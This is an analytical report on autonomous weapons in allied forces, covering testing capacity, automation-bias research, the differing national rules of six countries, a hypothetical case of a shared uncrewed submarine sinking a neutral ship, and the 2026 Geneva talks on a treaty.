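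DOT&E wants test areas where many uncrewed vehicles can operate together safely, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments to record what they do. It also needs more people skilled in software integration and data analysis to quantify the risks of systems that use AI. It plans to study which skills it lost in the recent cuts. The Pentagon is short of test capacity for autonomous systems just as the Air Force has raised its order target to 500 wingmen.

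### Whether allies accept each other's results

Allies can put a tighter limit on a machine's failure rate by pooling their tests. If three countries each complete 100 trials of the same vehicle without a failure, each can rule out a failure rate above 3 per cent from its own results, and above 1 per cent from the pooled results. This works only if all three run the same software and share full test records, including failures, rather than just a certificate.

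NATO members accept one another's inspections of defence factories under a long-standing agreement, and US law allows the Pentagon to share test ranges with allies. Neither arrangement obliges a country to accept an ally's judgment that an autonomous weapon works. Germany ran its own trials of the HX-2 at Meppen rather than rely on the drone's results in Britain, Kenya or Ukraine, or on the trials in Portugal a month earlier. Germany says armed forces must thoroughly test how a loitering munition's components interact before using the weapon. The AUKUS governments have not announced that one partner's tests of an armed uncrewed submarine will count for the others.

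Allies have reason to be cautious about relying on each other's test results when conditions differ. A boat that avoids collisions off California may not avoid them among Baltic ferries in fog. Secrecy is harder to justify, because a government that hides how its jammers defeated a vehicle leaves its allies to discover the weakness in combat. Partners could begin by accepting each other's results from tests that depend little on location, such as whether a vehicle rejects a forged order, and repeat only those that terrain, traffic or local jamming would affect.

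### Too much trust and too little

Armed forces rely on human supervisors to catch the mistakes that tests miss, but experiments give reason to doubt that people do this well. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low.

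Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found something similar with students in a simulated flight task in 1999. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events. Students with an aid that was usually right responded correctly to 59 per cent of them when the aid failed to alert them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them.

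More reliable software can reduce the overall error rate even if its operator is less alert. If software makes one mistake in 100 decisions and an alert operator catches four-fifths of them, two in 1,000 decisions go wrong. If the software improves to one mistake in 1,000 and a complacent operator catches a third, fewer than one in 1,000 go wrong. But planners would greatly underestimate the errors if they assumed the operator would still catch four-fifths of the mistakes, because that rate came from working with the less reliable software.

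Distrust causes different mistakes. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked people to find a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Most preferred their own judgment even after learning that a computer aid made half as many errors as they did. A drone crew that distrusts automation in this way may override a correct warning, or steer by video when automatic guidance would have kept working despite the jamming. It may also leave the drones in storage. According to the German presentation, about 40 per cent of the HF-1s delivered to Ukraine were still in its inventory in November 2025, after complaints that they were expensive and ineffective. A planned switch to the HX-2 may be part of the reason.

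Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it by having 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable were more balanced. The participants were members of the public who were not under fire, so the results may not apply to trained crews.

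Practice with real failures seems more useful than general warnings. In a 2008 German experiment, trainees who had seen an automated aid fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Armed forces could insert false identifications into exercises without telling the operators, and record how many the operators catch. The forces would need to repeat this as the software improves, because operators get less practice at spotting mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

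## How national rules differ and who answers for a shared machine

The United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all hold that people must remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do. None of the six has published a rule that a person must approve every attack. They differ on how much human involvement is enough, who checks a weapon before forces use it, and which weapons they refuse to build. When one ally's officer directs another ally's machine, two or three of these policies can apply to the same shot.

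### The American directive and its pending revision

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans no type of weapon outright, but many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials.

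Before formal development, those officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings go well beyond what the officials approved.

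The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. An uncrewed boat could therefore shoot down drones by itself without senior review, provided an operator could stop it. A submerged vehicle out of contact would not qualify because nobody would be supervising it. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, and this may cover the "non-kinetic effector" that Britain is developing for the AUKUS submarines.

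This text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive. No replacement is publicly known. The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, writes in *Noteworthy* that it lasted more than ten years before its first major update. Annual changes would help the rules keep up with the technology, but an ally that had matched its procedures to the American rules would have to check them every year.

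Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

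Congress has taken some interest. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists a provision on notification when the Pentagon waives the review. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported further steps in July 2026. The Institute for Law & AI found provisions on autonomous weapons in drafts of the next defence bill. Gallego asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if a revised directive shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

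### Five allied policies

Britain's policy statement of June 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person supervising in real time or setting the weapon's limits beforehand. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, of November 2024, sets the working rules for military AI in general. It requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and senior officers in each part of the ministry to take responsibility for AI, but it does not require approval of each attack.

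Australia's fullest public explanation of its position is a working paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2019. The paper describes a "system of control" that runs from design and legal review through training to rules of engagement and checks after use. On this view, final approval is one of many ways people exercise control, and a weapon can be acceptable without that approval if the other controls are strong enough.

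Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines for AI in defence equipment in June 2025. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk according to how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. Japan will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The guidelines cover research and development, so they would apply more clearly to AI that Japan develops with the United States for a wingman aircraft than to a finished aircraft that Japan bought.

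German governments have stated their policy mainly in coalition agreements. The 2021 agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control. The word "completely" makes this a narrow rejection, since a weapon that a person can switch off is not completely beyond human control.

The Dutch government adopted meaningful human control as its standard in 2016, on the advice of two expert councils, and confirmed it in 2022. The councils described people as being in the "wider loop", meaning that they choose the type of target, the area and the moment of launch. A Dutch commander could therefore exercise meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can recall after launch.

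| Country | Main text | Must a person approve each attack? | Who reviews the weapon | What the policy rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | No | Lawyers, plus senior officials for many autonomous weapons | No type of weapon outright |
| Britain | Policy statement, June 2022, and JSP 936, November 2024 | No | Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre | Weapons without context-appropriate human involvement |
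| Australia | Working paper, 2019 | No | Defence department lawyers | Weapons it could not use lawfully |
| Japan | Guidelines, June 2025 | Not specified | Defence ministry, in a legal and then a technical review | Fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement |
| Germany | Coalition agreement, 2021 | No | Defence ministry | Lethal weapons completely beyond human control |
| Netherlands | Government positions, 2016 and 2022 | No | A committee that advises the defence minister | Weapons without meaningful human control |

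The policies differ more in wording than in what they would allow. An uncrewed submarine authorized to attack one class of minelayer in a closed area for six hours could pass the American test after senior review, the British test because a person set its limits, and the Dutch test because a person chose the target type and the place. Japan and Germany would have to decide whether the launch decision is enough human involvement, and neither has publicly said whether it is.

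All six also endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI in 2023, which calls for legal reviews and a responsible human chain of command but is not legally binding.

### A neutral ship and three countries' equipment

Suppose Australia and Britain are at war with a state that is mining a strait. The United States supplies weapons but has not joined the fighting. The Royal Navy assigns an armed uncrewed submarine, a successor to the experimental Excalibur, to an Australian-led task group. An Australian officer directs it from a control station near Perth.

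The vehicle reports that it has found an enemy minelayer, with 90 per cent confidence. The officer sees no other shipping on the plot and approves the attack. An American torpedo then sinks a neutral freighter and kills 12 of its crew. The British software had misidentified the freighter because its engine was the same type as the minelayer's and sounded the same. British engineers had seen this mistake in two of 60 trials and recorded it in a test report, but nobody sent the report to Australia.

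### Who was in command

Allied forces normally separate full command, a state's complete authority over its own forces, from operational control, the power to assign missions. States hardly ever give up full command, but they can lend operational control to an ally for a particular purpose. Britain could therefore have recalled the submarine at any time, while Australia decided where it went and what it attacked. The Australian officer remained under Australian command throughout. These terms come from NATO, and the AUKUS partners have not published how they would apply them to uncrewed submarines.

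States that lend forces also keep limits on their use. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Australian officers in the American-led headquarters could refuse targets for Australian aircraft. This arrangement, known as holding a "red card", is easy to apply when the crew and the aircraft come from the same country. A pilot in flight can also refuse a forbidden order.

The submarine in this case is subject to both Australian and British limits. If Australia's rules allow attacks on any minelayer and Britain's allow them only on minelayers that have left port, the stricter rule should apply, because it permits only attacks that both countries allow. But the Australian officer may not know the British rule in detail. Britain could put a liaison officer in the control station or write the rule into the vehicle's software. A liaison officer can explain a refusal and reconsider it, but has to be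 awake and in contact. The software works when the link is down, but it can block a shot that both governments would have wanted.

The torpedo is also subject to American conditions. US law requires foreign buyers to agree not to pass American weapons to another country, or use them for purposes other than those of the sale, without the president's consent. Britain can argue that it never passed the torpedo to anyone because it stayed aboard a British vessel. Washington could reply that the country whose officer decides when to fire has the use of the weapon. The partners would need to settle this before a war, since a dispute over consent could keep an armed submarine in port.

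Germany's parliament must approve deployments in which German soldiers take part in armed operations. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that this requirement had covered German crew aboard NATO radar aircraft over Turkey, even though they fired no weapons. If Germany lent an uncrewed jet to an ally and kept all its soldiers at home, the government could argue that it needed no vote. That would defeat much of the law's purpose, because German weapons could be used in a war that parliament had never debated.

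### Three reviews, none of the whole

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews under its own policy since the 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 requires them for any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the department acquires or modifies.

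In the submarine case, American lawyers would have reviewed the Mk 48 torpedo long ago, as a weapon that a crew fires at a ship it has been tracking. British lawyers would have reviewed the armed submarine. Australian lawyers should have reviewed it too, though they might have thought there was nothing to review because Australia neither developed nor bought the vehicle. Article 36 also covers "adoption" and "method of warfare", and directing an ally's uncrewed submarine against shipping from a control room is a new method for the Australian navy.

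Even three careful reviews could miss the fault. The torpedo was lawful, and so was the submarine when its software worked properly. The danger came from pairing British identification with an officer who could not check it and did not know its error rate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. A review on that basis would have had to examine the fault. Such reviews would also cover old missiles fitted with new software that chooses their targets.

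Article 36 does not oblige states to share their reviews, and few publish them. Britain could have sent Australia the test report the officer needed without revealing its legal advice.

### Which state is responsible

The neutral state would first have to show that the sinking broke international law. Attackers at sea must take feasible steps to confirm that a target is military, and they may attack a neutral merchant ship only in narrow cases, such as when it runs a blockade and refuses to stop after a warning. Many military lawyers hold that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break these rules. The neutral state would answer that its ship was neutral whatever the officer believed, and that it was unreasonable to rely on a software report alone when approving the attack.

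Governments often pay compensation without settling who was legally responsible. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

If the sinking was unlawful, the analysis starts with the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts treat most of them as established law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include its armed forces. The officer is an organ of Australia, so Australia is responsible for the attack.

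Australia might try to shift responsibility to Britain under Article 6, which covers organs that one state places at another's disposal. Britain would be responsible for the Australian officer's acts if the officer had joined a British crew and acted only on British orders, but in this case the officer followed Australian orders. The European Court of Human Rights took a strict view of such transfers in *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), which concerned a Dutch soldier who had fired on a car at a checkpoint in Iraq. The Dutch troops were serving in a sector under British command, but the court held the Netherlands responsible because it had kept full command of them.

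The submarine does not change this result, because Article 6 applies to people and institutions that exercise a state's authority, and a machine is neither. Britain lent Australia a tool, and the loan did not make Australia's attacks with it British acts.

Britain may still be responsible for helping. Under Article 16, a state that assists another's unlawful act shares responsibility if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been unlawful for the helper. Britain knew that its software sometimes mistook one ship for another, but it did not know about this attack. Under the commission's commentary, the helper must also have meant to facilitate the wrongful act, so a forgotten test report would probably not be enough to make Britain responsible. The answer would be different if British headquarters had been watching the same plot, recognised the freighter and kept silent.

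This result is unsatisfying because the British failure contributed as much to the deaths as anything the Australian officer did. The neutral state could allege a separate British breach, such as putting the vehicle into service without a proper review. But Article 36 is about whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and a weapon that is right in 58 trials out of 60 might well pass.

The case against the United States is weaker still. It did not know how the submarine would choose its targets, and the torpedo it supplied worked as designed. If American engineers had helped train the recognition software and seen the same error, the case would look more like the one against Britain.

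Where several states are responsible for one wrongful act, Article 47 lets the injured state claim against any of them, though it cannot collect more than its total loss. For example, Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia, Britain and New Zealand had administered together. In 1992 the court let the case continue against Australia alone. Australia settled for A$107 million, and the other two later each contributed A$12 million, about 11 per cent of the sum.

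The AUKUS partners could agree in advance how to split the bill for damage caused by a shared machine. NATO members did this in 1951 for damage that visiting troops cause on official duty, agreeing that the sending state would pay 75 per cent and the host country 25 per cent. That formula was written for events such as traffic accidents and does not cover a sinking in wartime. A similar formula for shared machines would at least give the partners a financial reason to send each other test reports. Caithness Business' *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* (2026) called the defence treaty that Britain and Australia concluded at Geelong in July 2025 a framework for their deepest cooperation in generations, but the treaty is about crewed nuclear-powered submarines.

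### Whom a court could punish

Although a state can pay compensation, only individuals can be imprisoned. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which binds Britain and Australia, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. The Australian officer meant to sink a minelayer and so lacked that intent. So did the American crew that destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges.

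The officer could still face a charge of negligence under Australian military law. The prosecution would have to show what a competent officer would have done differently. The officer would have a fairly good defence, because the plot was empty apart from the 90 per cent figure and a minelayer was in the area.

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order if they did nothing when they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing them. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no crime for its commander to prevent. Just Security identified a similar problem with a drone swarm that pursues tanks after their formation has scattered. If the swarm then breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

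The engineers are even further from the event, and they recorded the fault, as they should have. The official who failed to pass on the report may have broken a British rule on handling test data, but this was hardly a crime against the ship, which had not yet sailed.

Suing the manufacturer is also difficult. After the Vincennes case, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that helped build the cruiser's Aegis combat system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* because they arose from combat. The freighter's owners could expect the same defence from an American supplier.

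### Whether autonomy leaves nobody answerable

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of problem in 2004 as a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and his argument has four steps:

1. A just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each wrongful death.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users of the machine's limits, or if it learned to behave in ways they could not predict.
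3. The commander is not responsible for a choice that the machine made and that the commander could not foresee.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use such weapons at all.

Critics mostly attack the third step. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may choose wrongly has decided to take that risk, as has an artillery officer who knows that some shells will land wide. This reasoning works well when the commander knows the size of the risk. The Australian officer did not, because the error rate, two in 60 trials, was in a British report. He or she would have the same excuse as an artillery officer whose range tables were wrong.

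Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) assign responsibility by setting standards, as engineers do with bridges, rather than by examining each death separately. The authorities decide how often a weapon may fail, manufacturers must meet that figure, and commanders must use the weapon only as intended. If the limit for false identifications was one in 1,000 and the software's rate was one in 30, whoever approved it is to blame. The people who set the limit have to defend it if the software met it. This approach gives each person a definite duty, but someone has to test whether the weapon meets the limit. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and the imaginary British programme ran 60.

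A third reply challenges the first step on the grounds that wars have always included deaths for which no individual deserved punishment. People made the decisions in the Vincennes and Kunduz attacks, and nobody went to prison for either. The law requires intent for the gravest crimes, which leaves a gap whether or not a machine is involved. Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious harm from its weapons without proof that anyone was at fault. That would help the families of the 12 sailors and be simple to apply to the freighter, but it would be less satisfying to people who think a wrongful death calls for blame as well as money.

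The replies defeat the claim that nobody *can* be answerable, but a practical problem remains, and autonomy and alliances make it worse. When a human lookout misidentifies a ship, an inquiry can at least examine what the lookout believed. With a shared machine, the mistake may come from a label that an engineer in one country chose, a report that an official in another set aside, and an approval that someone in a third gave. Each of them may have done something slightly wrong or nothing wrong.

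Another danger is that one person takes too much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who is blamed when a largely automatic system fails a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The Australian officer is the obvious person to be blamed in this way, as the last to touch the controls. Partners could reduce both dangers by naming, before each mission, who answers for the target data, the software version and the order to attack, and by agreeing that a joint inquiry may see all three countries' records.

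The American memorandum of June 2026 gives little guidance on who answers for deaths from a mistaken attack. It lists accountability as one of its four principles, but the duties it gives commanders under that heading concern free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties.

### What the supplier can refuse or switch off

Companies also hold some control over these machines. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to the waters near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Governments can also withhold support. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week.

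On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and tried to set those limits by contract. The Pentagon rejected the limits on 27 February, and it also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

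Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

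Both sides had a serious point. A force that has planned an operation around software cannot let a company withdraw it halfway through, and a chief executive, unlike a government, cannot be voted out. But the company may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a supplier that must allow every lawful use loses its main way to prevent dangerous ones.

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It says no company may have the ability to disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not extend this protection to allies that buy the same software. If an American supplier changed a recognition model in a Dutch or Australian aircraft with Washington's approval but nobody told the buyer, the supplier would still have complied with the American rule.

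An ally could ask for the same clause in its contracts, with approval coming from its own government instead of the American one. It would have a good argument, since an American court has now accepted that a supplier's power over a model can be a security risk. But a buyer of 20 aircraft has much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, and the contract would not stop the US government from ordering the supplier to cut off support.

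The dispute also means that allies cannot rely on American companies to keep limits on autonomous weapons in the products they sell to armed forces. The Netherlands would have to write its requirement of meaningful human control into its own software and contracts. The Pentagon's designations could also affect equipment that allies supply. If a British payload for the shared submarines contained a model from a designated company, the American navy might be unable to use the payload, even if British ministers had no objection. None of the AUKUS vehicles is known to run Anthropic's models.

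### The British-American partnership

On 22 September 2026, three days before the appeals ruling, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI defence partnership with the United States while at the UN General Assembly, according to *英美拟构建AI防务伙伴关系* (2026) in the Chinese military newspaper 中国国防报. The partnership brings together the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that they will work on "trusted and interoperable" AI and autonomous systems for places such as sea lanes and airspace, and on protecting critical infrastructure.

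These are commitments to develop technology together. The reported aims do not include a common rule on who must approve an attack, a shared weapon review or a division of liability. The choice of offices also suggests a focus on technology. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's AI office issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, but it is not among the officials who approve an autonomous weapon. The partnership could therefore bring the two countries' tests closer together, which would help an officer in the Australian officer's position if the submarine case involved Britain and the United States. But it has no obvious way to align their policies on the use of force.

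Earlier agreements between Britain and the United States were also technical. ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech* described a four-year research agreement under which their laboratories shared data and algorithms on a common platform. In March 2026 the two governments said they intended to set common data standards for defences against drones (Scher, 2026, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*). With such a standard, a British radar can pass a target to an American gun in a format the gun can use. Whether the gun's crew may fire still depends on American rules, and the radar's operators may be working under stricter ones.

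Britain and the United States could cooperate for years without noticing much difference between their rules, because "context-appropriate human involvement" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" are both loose enough to cover most arrangements. The difference may first matter when the Pentagon next revises the American directive, which it can do without asking Britain.

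## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Only a treaty could bind both Britain and the United States to a rule on autonomous weapons. The obvious place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons and has 128 parties. In September 2026 government experts in Geneva agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons and sets out some non-binding principles for using them. The parties met in November to decide what to do with the text, but could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

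### The convention and its experts

States adopted the convention in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols on specific types of weapon. It now has five, including one on incendiary weapons and one on lasers designed to blind. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that this lets individual great powers block the rest.

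According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is nearly right. The parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened the rules on mines in 1996. They added a protocol in 2003, but it covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outright gave up on consensus and wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, neither of which Russia or the United States has joined.

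In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in 2023 they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

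### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the GGE on LAWS, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A later version from the chair, which Sari quotes, specifies intervention "by a human operating the system". Under that wording, a commander who plans the mission before launch presumably does not count as intervening.

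Hours before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch read an interpretation of it into the record, according to another United Nations transcript. Because the definition says "is capable of", a weapon meets it if it can find, choose and attack a target by itself, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

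The definition leaves out weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". A weapon that picks among the tanks in a particular formation is therefore excluded if officers have already identified that formation. The definition does cover a weapon that is given a category, such as any tank of a certain model, and selects the objects to attack itself. The Pentagon draws much the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which may have made the definition easier for Washington to accept. Both approaches have the same problem when the tanks scatter before the weapon arrives.

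### Human control, and what is banned or regulated

In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The September text uses "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations).

Italy understood the text to allow direct or indirect human control. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Both readings would allow a commander to set limits on a weapon and then lose contact with it.

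The first tier of the text bans some weapons, and the second regulates the rest. States disagree about how much the first tier bans. France saw "clear prohibitions" in it, Brazil said the group had diluted them, and Cuba complained that prohibitions had disappeared. The Red Cross said the report mostly restates general rules of existing law. The states' comments at the preparatory meeting show what the group kept and dropped in the final days.

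| Subject | In the September text | Dropped before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons | Prohibitions that follow from existing law | An explicit ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit |
| Human role | Control and human judgment, with some measures to secure them | A person's authorisation for major changes to the mission or targets |
| Technical standards | Users can understand the anticipated effects, and developers reduce bias | Reliability, predictability and traceability |
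| Legal review | Review according to each state's obligations | Review after a modification |
| Responsibility | It stays with people, not machines | References to ethics |

Austria blamed these late changes on "a few delegations", which it did not name. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as weaker than the group's progress justified but enough to start negotiations.

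The losses of traceability and of review after modification matter particularly for allies. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct how a weapon reached its decision. Without it, they may be unable to tell whether an attack on the wrong ship began with one country's sensor or another's software. Review after modification matters because developers may change the software every few weeks. The United States said the group had run out of time on reviews of modified weapons and should return to them.

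### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia promptly blocked the agenda. By midweek the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which counted states that were merely open to a binding text as supporters. The Guardian put the number pushing for new law at more than 100. A year earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate.

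The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of what happened to the proposal behind closed doors, though he plainly favours a treaty:

1. By Thursday evening the key terms were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
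2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night the treaty's supporters accepted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. At first the draft presumed that the result would be a protocol, and then it dropped that too.
4. At about 2 a.m. the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
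5. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted this shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist.

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States' role is less clear. Jurist reports that it favoured voluntary norms, and Løvold says both countries weakened the text during the week. But in his account of the last hours, only Russia rejected the 2 a.m. version, so the United States never had to say whether it would accept it.

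The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. Unlike that committee's mandate, however, the Geneva mandate does not name a convention as its goal. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward". It is a step forward because the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just elements of one, but it is a small one because the same states can still block the instrument in 2028.

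### How the allies divided

Belgium and New Zealand joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in leading the push for a treaty within a year. Belgium did so even though Belgian institutions helped write the swarming software for Europe's iMUGS ground robots. New Zealand had said in September that it wanted a mandate to negotiate and that renewing the old one "would not be adequate". Norway, which hosted the trial of armed ground robots, also wanted negotiations aimed at a binding instrument, with room for non-binding guidelines alongside it.

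France and Germany took positions closer to the middle. At the preparatory meeting, France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. It wanted more work on limiting a machine's ability to change its own mission. Germany called for "a meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. Several treaty supporters welcomed a paper on possible ways forward that the two countries had written with Belgium and Singapore.

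Britain asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the September consensus, but did not call for a treaty or negotiations. Japan similarly asked for continued discussion towards rules that could command consensus and balance humanitarian and security concerns. Since consensus had to include Russia and the United States, both positions gave those two governments a great deal of influence over the result.

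As chair of the expert group, the Netherlands had reason to stay neutral. In den Bosch called the September report "a monumental result", and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called it an important step in regulating these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Neither remark shows whether the Dutch government wanted a binding treaty.

Australia and Ukraine did not speak in the September debate on the report. Australia told the General Assembly in 2023 that it was committed to the expert group and wanted it to continue (United Nations), but the group did not yet have a draft, so this statement does not show what Australia wanted in 2026. Ukraine's position is also unclear. It needs weapons that work under Russian jamming, but it has more reason than most countries to want limits on Russia's autonomous weapons.

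Turkey was the NATO member most openly against a treaty, saying that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Italy, its partner in drone building, was more favourable and spoke of refining the definition in negotiations on a future instrument.

### Whether a treaty would help

All sides accept that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether those laws are specific enough.

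Existing law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but does not specify how much a person must know about a target or how long an authorisation may last. Austria warned that each state would fill such gaps in its own way. Allies that share machines would be the first to face the resulting differences. A treaty could set common minimum requirements, which a buyer could write into its contract with a foreign supplier.

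Opponents can answer that a treaty negotiated by consensus would be as vague as the national policies. The September text is evidence for this, since "control and human judgment" could describe almost any attack that somebody planned. But this is an argument against giving every state a veto, and a treaty among willing states could be stricter.

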